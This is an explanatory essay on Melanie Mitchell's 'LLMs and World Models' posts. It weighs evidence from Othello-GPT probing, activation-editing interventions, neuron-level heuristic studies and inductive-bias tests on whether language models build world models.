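# Melanie Mitchell's "LLMs and World Models" posts and the evidence they weigh

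## What Mitchell asks and what she means by a world model

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and from that one task the networks learn to answer questions, write computer code and hold long conversations. Researchers disagree about how the networks do this. Some think that a language model builds a world model, an internal representation of how part of the world is arranged or works, and uses it to choose its words. Others think that it relies on memorised text or on a very large set of rules of thumb.

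On 13 February 2025 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published two posts in her Substack newsletter on whether large language models have developed abstract world models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she sets out the rival views and tries to define "world model". In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she weighs the evidence, most of it from Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that large language models have developed such models.

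### Inside a language model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, a type of network. In his recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas (2024) describes a transformer as a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention brings information from other positions in the text into each list, and a second operation then reworks each list separately. The network uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable.

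The network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, with no labels to show what they represent. If a language model represents the world while it reads, that representation must be somewhere in its activations, and much of the research Mitchell reviews looks for it there.

Andreas gives an example of how such a representation would be useful. Janet and Penny go shopping for a present for Jack. Janet says she will buy him a top, and Penny tells her not to, because he already has one. In 2020 GPT-3, then among the best language models, continued the story by having Janet promise to buy Jack a top. The continuation stayed on topic and gave the next line to the right speaker, but it didn't make sense after Penny's objection. A model that kept track of who owned what would not have written it. Newer models handle this story correctly, but that doesn't show whether they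 now keep track of who owns what or are only better at imitating text by people who do.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell approaches the question through older machine-learning systems, which often solved a problem without learning what their makers meant to teach. *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) discusses one such system, a network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It did well on photographs like those it had trained on, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Justin Ko, one of the researchers, explains in Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer diagnosis* that the images with rulers in their data were more often malignant, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. The ruler therefore helped the network classify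 photographs in that collection, but it would be a poor clue elsewhere.

Her other main example is the game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C to play it. A3C was a leading method of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The researchers then moved the paddle up a few pixels and tested A3C without retraining it. A3C averaged 0.60 points per episode, while their own program, which learns explicit rules of cause and effect about objects and plans with them, averaged 41.42.

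That gap should be interpreted with care, because the rival program started with a list of the objects on the screen, and A3C's average rose to 11.10 when it received similar information. Kansky and colleagues also do not report A3C's score on the unaltered game, so the size of its fall is unknown. In another test, which bears more directly on the cause, they made bricks of some colours earn a point and others lose one. They scattered the colours at random during training, then put all the point-earning bricks on one side. A3C showed no preference for that side. Mitchell thinks the system had no notion of a paddle, a ball or a brick, and had learned to react to patterns of pixels specific to the version it knew. She finds the same weakness in a 2019 language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another but relied largely on how many words the two had in common.

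### Three explanations for the success of language models

Today's models are much less brittle than these, and Mitchell offers three possible reasons. They may have more or less memorised their training text and retrieve it approximately when given a new problem. They may have learned shortcuts of the old kind, but in far greater number and detail. Or they may have robust world models like those people seem to rely on.

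Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that LLMs have world models. He made the case in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he granted that a network trained on text may look as if it is only learning statistical correlations. But he argued that to compress those correlations really well, the network has to learn something about the process that produced the text. He calls text "a projection of the world" because people wrote it about their world, and he argues that a network that predicts it well enough learns some of what that world is like.

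This argument concerns what very good prediction would require. It does not settle whether any actual network predicts in that way, since a large enough collection of shortcuts might predict nearly as well. Sutskever himself later said, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that these systems "generalize dramatically worse than people". A network could have a world model and still generalise badly, but the remark suggests that these systems may lack the robustness Mitchell has in mind.

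Mitchell places Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, on the other side, as researchers who credit much of the models' success to approximate retrieval from a huge memorised store. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have gone further, asserting that no system trained on language alone will come near human intelligence, however long it is trained. This claim is about text as a source of knowledge, and its truth doesn't depend on the claim about retrieval. LeCun does, however, support world models and has proposed building AI agents around them.

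To show how divided the field was, Mitchell cites *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey in which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked language-processing researchers whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. The split varied considerably by where people worked, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing and only 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily over-represented, so the even division may partly reflect who replied. The survey predates ChatGPT, its question concerned what a model could do in principle, and respondents decided for themselves what "understand" meant.

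### Definitions and four tests

"World model" is hardly a clearer term than "understanding". The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. Mitchell quotes several definitions from the AI literature. In the loosest, a world model is any set of internal representations "that simulate aspects of the external world". A stricter one requires the representations to preserve the causal structure of the environment to the extent that the agent's tasks require. The most demanding adds that they must affect behaviour and be in an "algorithmically efficient" form, which Mitchell takes to mean that the agent can use them without too much work. Reinforcement-learning researchers instead use the term for a system that predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. The survey *World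 Models* (2026) still found no universally accepted definition.

From these definitions, and from the way Mitchell applies them in her second post, one can draw four tests for a suspected world model:

1. Does the system actually use the representation to produce its output?
2. Is the representation abstract, meaning compressed and general, or is it a large set of associations tied to particular cases?
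3. Is it easy to use, so that the system can get answers from it with little extra work?
4. Does it allow the system to adapt to situations unlike those it trained on?

Mitchell's posts use "causal" in two senses, an ambiguity that the wording of the first test settles. She defines world models as capturing something causal about the world, such as what makes a ball bounce, but she calls Othello-GPT's representation causal because it affects the network's own predictions. Experimenters can check the second property fairly directly by changing the activations and watching the output. In an early case, a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews contained a single unit whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

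The second and fourth tests are also closely related. Mitchell tends to judge whether a representation is abstract by asking whether it would carry over to a new situation, such as a larger Othello board. The two tests can still give different results, because a network might contain a compact description of one game but have no way to apply it to another.

How much turns on the choice of tests becomes clear from a definition that appeared five months after her posts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out conditions that an experimenter could check. (All three had worked on the first Othello-GPT paper.) Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data about it that reach the network, and $f_1$ the network's computation up to some layer. The activations at that layer contain a world model if

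$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world and $g$ is a function that reads this description off the activations. In practice the two sides need only be approximately equal. Both functions have to be simple, and $g$ is often restricted to weighted sums. Without that restriction $g$ could do the hard work itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues add further conditions. An equally simple function must not be able to get the description straight from the input, or the network has learned nothing new, and the task must not amount to producing the description as output. To count as causal, the model must also determine some aspect of what the network does.

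Li and colleagues' standard covers Mitchell's first test and, because it requires $g$ to be simple, part of her third. It does not require the network to cope with new situations or work out the results of actions. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model, if one used Li and colleagues' standard and the other used Mitchell's.

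### From look-up table to simulator

To address this confusion, Mitchell adopts an idea from Andreas, who proposed in a July 2024 blog post, *Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building*, that being a model is a matter of degree. The degree depends on which questions a user can answer with the model and how much work that takes. Andreas explained the idea again in his lecture that August, and both he and Mitchell illustrate it with the solar system.

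A look-up table, a fixed list of questions with stored answers, is at the bottom. It can name the planet nearest the Sun if someone has entered that answer. It can't answer a question that nobody entered, even if the answer follows from other entries. Li and colleagues have the same limit in mind when they observe that a program could make perfect predictions for noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences without having any useful model of the game.

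A map does better, because a user can work out from a chart of planetary distances how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, even though nobody wrote that figure down. But a map is static, so it can't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits, can. By turning the crank far enough, a user can also find out when the next eclipse is due. But the orrery's gears are built for the actual orbits. To find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, a user would have to take it apart, calculate the new orbits and rebuild it.

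A simulator that computes the gravitational forces can answer that question and show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. It takes more resources to run, and the user has to specify much more before it produces anything. It is also limited by what its makers put in, so a program that computes only gravity cannot show what Jupiter's red spot is made of.

Mitchell thinks that people presumably reason with something like a simulator in everyday life. Her example is a street photograph that includes a woman on a mobile phone and a dog. A driver arriving at the scene could tell at a glance roughly what everyone was doing and why, and could guess what would happen if he honked the horn. Mitchell also sees a puzzle in comparing world models to maps and orreries. These tools need someone to read them, and scientists do not yet understand what plays the part of the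 reader inside a brain or a neural network.

Mitchell places most claims that language models have world models towards the lower end of the spectrum. The arrangements of words or place names that researchers find inside language models, where items that occur in similar contexts lie close together, are maps. Li and colleagues show that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the same kind, which is a reason not to make too much of these findings. The ability to follow who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery because it tracks change, though it does not represent causes in the wider world. Mitchell knows of little evidence for anything like a detailed causal simulator. Andreas similarly places language models "somewhere between maps and orreries", but he allows that models may start to move higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate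 steps.

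## Reading the board out of Othello-GPT

In Othello, the game behind most of Mitchell's evidence, two players put black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Every new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

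A written record of an Othello game lists only the squares where the players put their discs. It leaves out the flips, although one move can flip discs several squares away and a disc may change colour many times. Someone with only the list would normally replay the game on a board to work out which moves were legal.

### Learning legal moves from lists

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, and trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in each. It has eight layers, about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. The tokens began as arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4, that there was a board, or that there were two players.

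The researchers then checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal in games outside the training set. It was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. For a copy trained on tournament games between people, the rate was 5.17%, but the researchers had only about 140,000 of those games.

There are far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them, but the researchers also tested that explanation directly. They withheld a quarter of all possible games from training by removing every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. The new network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had not trained on. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have come up in training. But the network receives only moves, so it would still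 have had to infer that two different sequences lead to the same position.

### Probes and Mitchell's objection

Good predictions alone don't show that the network represents the board state, meaning whether each square is empty or holds a black or white disc. To look for this representation, Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read the contents of a square from Othello-GPT's activations. They began with linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations. These misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer.

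The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, which suggests it recovered very little about the colour of the discs. A square is occupied once somebody has played there, so weighted sums can pick out the occupied squares from the list of moves alone. About 47% of the squares in the data were occupied, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed each colour at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time.

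The researchers next tried nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks with one hidden layer. The probes trained on Othello-GPT's seventh layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares.

Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she "wasn't impressed". Othello-GPT was trained only on moves, but the probes were trained on the correct boards. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could learn to decode the list and work out the board itself, so its success would not show that Othello-GPT had done so. The 2025 definition from Li and colleagues guards against this by requiring a simple read-out, but it lets experimenters count a two-layer network of limited size as simple, so it would not by itself rule out these probes.

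The original paper contained some evidence against her objection. When the researchers trained the same kind of nonlinear probe on a network with random weights, it was wrong for about 26% of squares at every layer. Some information about the moves survives even in a random network, but the probes could not accurately reconstruct the board from it. On the trained network, their error fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh, which is hard to explain if the probes were working out the board by themselves. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because training might have arranged the record of moves in a form that was easier to decode, without the network working out the board.

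The paper's interventions, which edit the network's activations, are harder to explain away. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different board, such as one with a white disc changed to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because those layers also use unedited information from earlier moves. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

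Over 1,000 test cases, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible boards are the best answer to Mitchell's objection. If the activations held only a list of moves, the edit could not have replaced it with another legal list. Yet the network still predicted the moves that the rules would allow on such a board.

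Mitchell accepts in a footnote that this experiment showed a causal influence on the network's predictions. Her main text credits that finding to a later paper, so a reader who skipped the footnote would underestimate the original evidence.

### Mine and yours

The later paper also found out why the linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a square was black, white or empty, they asked whether it was "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. (Mitchell's post defines "mine" by the player who has just moved, which swaps the two names and makes no other difference.)

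In an example game, Black opens at E3, which flips the disc on E4, and White replies at D3, which flips D4. E5 stays black and D5 stays white. The variable $m$ is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and $t$ is $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's.

| Moves so far | Player to move | Square | $m$ | $t$ | $m \times t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | White | E5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |
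| E3 | White | D5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| E3, D3 | Black | E5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| E3, D3 | Black | D5 | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |

The colour is the product of the two numbers. Over many games, the probe for any one square has to deal with all four combinations. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ separately. A linear probe can only compute a score such as $am + bt + k$, with fixed numbers $a$, $b$ and $k$, and answer "black" when the score is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs

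$$a + b + k > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + k > 0.$$

Adding these gives $k > 0$. The two white cases require

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a + b + k < 0,$$

and adding these gives $k < 0$. No choice of numbers satisfies all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$ in the required way, which would explain why the nonlinear probes succeeded. A linear probe that only has to report $m$ doesn't need to combine anything.

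When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to label pieces "black" or "white", accuracy was about 75%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", linear probes at the last layer got 99.5% of squares right. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players under these labels, so a network that predicts moves for both sides can use one rule instead of two. The researchers also found that some of the network's attention heads, the units that bring in information from other moves, attend only to alternate moves in the list. Those heads separate the moves of the player whose turn it is from the opponent's.

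Because the probes were linear, the researchers could replace the first paper's elaborate edits with addition. Each probe gives a direction, a pattern of activations that stands for "this square is mine", for example. They changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of that pattern at every layer. Average errors against the edited board fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the older method's 0.12. They also erased discs, which the first paper had not tried, by adding the pattern for "empty". That cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

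From about the thirtieth move onwards, the full set of legal moves was sometimes correct in an earlier layer of the network than the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on. This is evidence that the network doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may use both the shortcut and the board.

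### How Mitchell and others reacted

Nanda and colleagues' result made Mitchell reconsider. A linear probe is too weak to replay a game from a list of moves, so her explanation for the nonlinear probe results could not account for this one. She and some collaborators then tried and failed to disprove the claims, which she reports left her even more impressed. Her post gives no details of those attempts, so readers can learn more from them about why she changed her mind than about the network. She now agrees that Othello-GPT's activations capture the board in a way that affects its predictions, but she still doubts that the representation is abstract and easy to use.

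Mitchell names Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, as other prominent researchers who had thought well of the original paper. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng (2023) called the work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". He had little doubt that models trained on human text also build world models, and cited as support that a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages.

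Ng is right about Othello-GPT if a world model only has to represent the current state of the game and influence the output. He extends this conclusion to language models, but that needs separate evidence because ordinary text differs from Othello transcripts. In Othello, the list of moves determines the whole board, and the training games always followed the rules. Ordinary text leaves out much of the situation it describes, and some text is false.

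### From separate squares to a board

Mitchell's doubts about abstraction are related to a criticism of the probing method. Accurate probes for all 64 squares show that the contents of each square are in the activations, but not whether the network represents the squares as parts of one board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that probes can miss the spatial relations between squares because they can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges information as a whole.

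Researchers trained seven types of language model on Othello, from the small GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to predict two moves in a row, they made errors in 3% to 6% of cases. Earlier training on ordinary text gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse at Othello when there were few games to learn from.

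Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's for the same game. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models was mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. In their examples, the square whose representation was closest to that of the predicted move's square was also next to that square on the board. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

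Yuan and Søgaard's evidence is broader, since it covers seven types of model, but it seems weaker on whether the models represent the board. The comparisons used versions trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games these still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time. Two models could also have similar activations because both keep a similar record of the moves. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations to find out what the models used.

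A study from May 2026 gives a better answer to their criticism. The usual linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to share information between them. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each possible content (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a linear map that turns Othello-GPT's activations into a matrix $B$. The score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

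$$r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

The probe uses the same vector for "mine" on every square, and the same vector for E5 whatever is on it. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for a probe with a separate direction for each state of each square. When Lee and colleagues used it to edit the network's internal board, the network's predictions matched the new position almost perfectly, even when they changed several squares at once.

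The reduction in parameters overstates how much structure the researchers found. A probe chooses among three possible contents for each square by comparing their scores, so it needs only two directions per square, or 128 in total, which take 65,536 parameters. The new probe is only about 14% smaller than that. The arrangement of the square vectors is more informative. When plotted, the vectors lay on a curved surface that followed the order of the board's rows and columns, although the training data didn't specify either. This is some evidence that the network represents a board and not just 64 separate facts.

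In the latest work, *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules as well as the position. They found that a linear probe on the network's activations classified moves as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

The interventions show that Othello-GPT passes the first of Mitchell's four tests, since the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves. How the network computes the board is still unknown, because either a compact procedure for replaying the game or a large collection of local rules could produce the same board in the activations, and a probe would read it equally well either way.

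## Rules of thumb or a compact model: how Othello-GPT computes the board

Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined Othello-GPT's neurons, the individual units that process information in each layer, to find out whether the network computes the board with a compact procedure or a large set of local rules. They published *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* on 2 July 2024 as an interim report from a training programme run by Nanda. Their best guess was that the network adds up the results of many local rules, each only sometimes right, rather than following a single procedure. Mitchell's doubts about Othello-GPT rest largely on this report.

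### A rule about A4

The network can identify empty squares from the moves played alone, and the attention heads in its first layer pass this information on. Nanda and colleagues found that immediately after that step, a linear probe could separate empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is harder because later moves can flip it.

Lin and colleagues traced one rule for ownership in detail. Neuron 421 in layer 1 (the eight layers are numbered from 0 to 7) becomes active when a player has just moved at A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", the label for discs that belong to the player who has just moved and is now the opponent. The neuron's response depends on B4 because neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses it unless B4 comes before A4 in the list of moves. If B4 does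 come first, three attention heads suppress neuron 377, so neuron 421 can become active.

Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black. The move traps the two white discs, which turn black. It is now White's turn, and B4, C4 and D4 all hold the opponent's discs, so the rule is right. But neuron 421's activation doesn't depend on the discs' colours. Suppose instead that B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all white, F4 is empty, and Black's move was legal because it trapped a white disc on B5 against a black one on C6. None of the white discs in row 4 flip, so they still belong to White, and the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the wrong player.

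When the rule misfired like this, Lin and colleagues found that the network still identified the right owner but took more layers to do so. They applied a probe at every layer and saw the labels of many squares switch back and forth in layers 0 to 4, before the board mostly settled around layer 5. One would expect this if other neurons outweighed the mistaken one. But the researchers didn't trace the corrections neuron by neuron, and they describe their evidence that rules cancel each other out as anecdotal.

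The rule also does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. D4 is one of the four squares that hold a disc from the start, which may be why the rule does not need a check for whether it is occupied. A rule for A3, B3, C3 and D3 would need that check.

### From the board to legal moves

Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. They treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation passes a threshold, and scored it by

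$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$, the precision, is the share of boards activating the neuron that contain one of its patterns, and $R$, the recall, is the share of boards containing one of its patterns that activate the neuron. An $F_1$ above 0.99 requires both to be above 0.98. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of the patterns with an $F_1$ above 0.99, and 90.6% with an $F_1$ above 0.9. Each neuron could cover several patterns, as long as they all made the same move legal.

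The researchers also tried ablation, switching off part of a network to see what it contributes. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. In layer 7, switching one off instead raised the move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that those layer 7 neurons even out the predictions, since moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones.

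Most of these detectors, unlike the A4 neuron, are not rules of thumb, because an empty square next to a line of white discs that ends in a black one is always a legal move for Black. Each detector is tied to particular squares, but together they are close to the rule of Othello written out case by case. What the researchers call a clock neuron is a better example of a heuristic. Its activity depends mainly on the number of moves played, which is a useful clue because corners and edges are rarely legal moves early in a game.

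Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for rules on a larger scale. Karvonen and Rager worked on both studies. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree, a flow chart that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

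In a more targeted test, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, such as a particular diagonal. The probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. This difference supports the rules they found. But even when the move depended on the targeted pattern, its probability fell below a tenth of its original value only 29% of the time, so the network evidently has other ways to reach the same prediction.

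The count of 913 neurons is better evidence of how Othello-GPT uses the board than of how it computes it, because layer 5 is mostly involved in choosing moves. Singh and colleagues found fewer rule-like neurons in the earlier layers, where the network computes the board. They also point to 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and cannot be described as local rules. Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis at UCLA, did find simple rules in the first layer of a network trained on six-by-six Othello. After splitting that layer's computation into more interpretable components, Zhang matched 58.1% of them to a simple rule with an $F_1$ above 0.99, though some of these may only record which moves the players have made.

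Nanda and colleagues also tested their finding that, late in games, the network often gets the legal moves right before it gets the full board right. The finding held when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each legal move possible. The probes become less accurate late in the game. The network may compute the board less fully because it has a shortcut, or it may have learned the shortcut because it computes the board poorly.

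Another of their findings suggests that the network learned something more general than a list of local rules. It represents which discs the latest move flipped, and a linear probe can read this from its activations. When the researchers removed the "flipped" signal for one disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Errors against the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Flipping is the central operation in Othello, but the training data did not label it.

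### Epicycles and eight layers

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell infers that if Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT has something more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and described the planets' paths with circles moving on circles. His system gave mostly accurate predictions, but it was complicated and did not show how the planets really move. Mitchell thinks a bag of heuristics would likewise predict well without being abstract or easy to use.

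The second part of that inference is doubtful, because a board computed by untidy rules can still be easy to use. Linear probes can read any square, and the pattern neurons in later layers respond to the same information. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network keeps several copies of the board. They erased the directions that their probe relied on in layer 5 and trained a new linear probe, which did no better than chance. The rules' outputs therefore seem to be collected in one place and in a convenient form.

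Her point about abstraction is stronger, but readers who commented on Lin and colleagues' report raised a difficulty with it. A transformer can't replay a game one move at a time. When it works out the board after move 31, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed about the previous moves. If the board after move 30 is ready in layer 5, only layer 6 and later layers can use it for move 31. The network has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues also say in a footnote that replaying the game would take as many layers as there are moves, and Lin and colleagues accept this.

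This rules out a single component that works out the flips for every move, which seems the most natural design. To compute the current flips, such a component would need the owner of each disc, which depends on its own results for earlier moves. The network has to work with boards that are only partly computed. One commenter suggested that partial results in Othello-GPT may take the form of "probably right, on the evidence so far". They could also take other forms. Alfred Wong's blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) considered the idea that the network builds up the board inductively, layer by layer.

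Another commenter argued that local checks would be hard to avoid even with a sound algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves consists of a few loops, but a computer running it makes many small checks on particular squares. If those checks all ran at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules to anyone without the source code. The commenter proposed asking whether a short description could generate all the rules.

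By that standard the evidence is mixed. The 1,036 patterns have a short description, since they are all instances of the rule for a legal move. The A4 rule does not seem to be an instance of anything so general, because it ignores the colours that decide whether a disc flips. Lin and colleagues traced only this one ownership rule in detail, and they say they cannot rule out that the network also learned a succinct algorithm. A limit of eight steps excludes replaying the game, but not every compact method.

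Lin and colleagues worry that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task and so has room to store rules that a smaller network would have to compress. Mitchell similarly suspects that people form general models because they are forced to by limits on their memory, speed and energy, and by a changing world.

### A larger board and new tasks

Examining neurons may not settle whether a representation is abstract, but researchers can also test whether the network adapts to something new. Mitchell's example is Othello on a ten-by-ten board, which she thinks a bag of heuristics could not handle. This test can't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a compact model, because Othello-GPT has only 60 move tokens and the larger board has 96 playable squares. Even a network with a perfect general grasp of Othello could not name a move in the two extra rows or columns. Researchers would have to add tokens,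 train the network further, and measure how quickly it learned.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test along these lines. It examines a network's inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to favour when it generalises from few examples. They reason that if a network has learned to represent Othello games as boards, it should also use that representation when it learns a new task.

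Vafa and colleagues trained their own 12-layer transformer on 20 million games, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. For the test they used 210 ten-move openings, all with the same moves in different orders, and the shorter sequences that begin them. They randomly labelled each distinct board 0 or 1 and fine-tuned (further trained) the network on 100 labelled examples. Then they recorded its answers for other sequences, and repeated the procedure with 100 different sets of labels.

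Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after the moves $x$, and $\hat m(x)$ the network's answer after fine-tuning. The researchers estimated two quantities:

$$S_{\text{same}} = \Pr\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$S_{\text{diff}} = 1 - \Pr\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

The first score is high if sequences that lead to the same board get the same answer, and the second is high if different boards often get different answers. Both are needed because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

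The transformer scored 0.703 for equal boards and 0.624 for different ones. An identical network with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore had not made the transformer more likely to give equal boards equal answers, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart. In four other types of network, training on Othello raised the score for equal boards but lowered it for different ones.

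The researchers then looked at which boards the trained transformer confused. The score for telling two boards apart was 0.458 when they had the same legal moves, compared with 0.625 when they didn't. The network seems to have learned the distinctions that mattered for its original task better than the others. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that it can sometimes predict legal moves before it has computed the whole board correctly.

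Another experiment in the same paper is more favourable to the network. Vafa and colleagues trained it to report which colour had more discs on the board, and it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without Othello training. It also did better on two similar tasks about where Black's discs were. This is probably because these tasks only require counting squares, whereas random labels require the network to treat each complete board as a unit. Othello-GPT's representation may help with new counting tasks even if the network does not generalise from the board by default.

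Their best-known experiment concerns planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems the search produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered the correct law every time.

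A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network may have been unable to learn the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and again failed to recover Newton's law. Still, predicting an orbit doesn't require a concept of force. Kepler described the planets' elliptical paths decades before Newton explained them. The experiment shows that the network did not learn Newton's law, but a network with a good model of orbital shapes might also fail the test.

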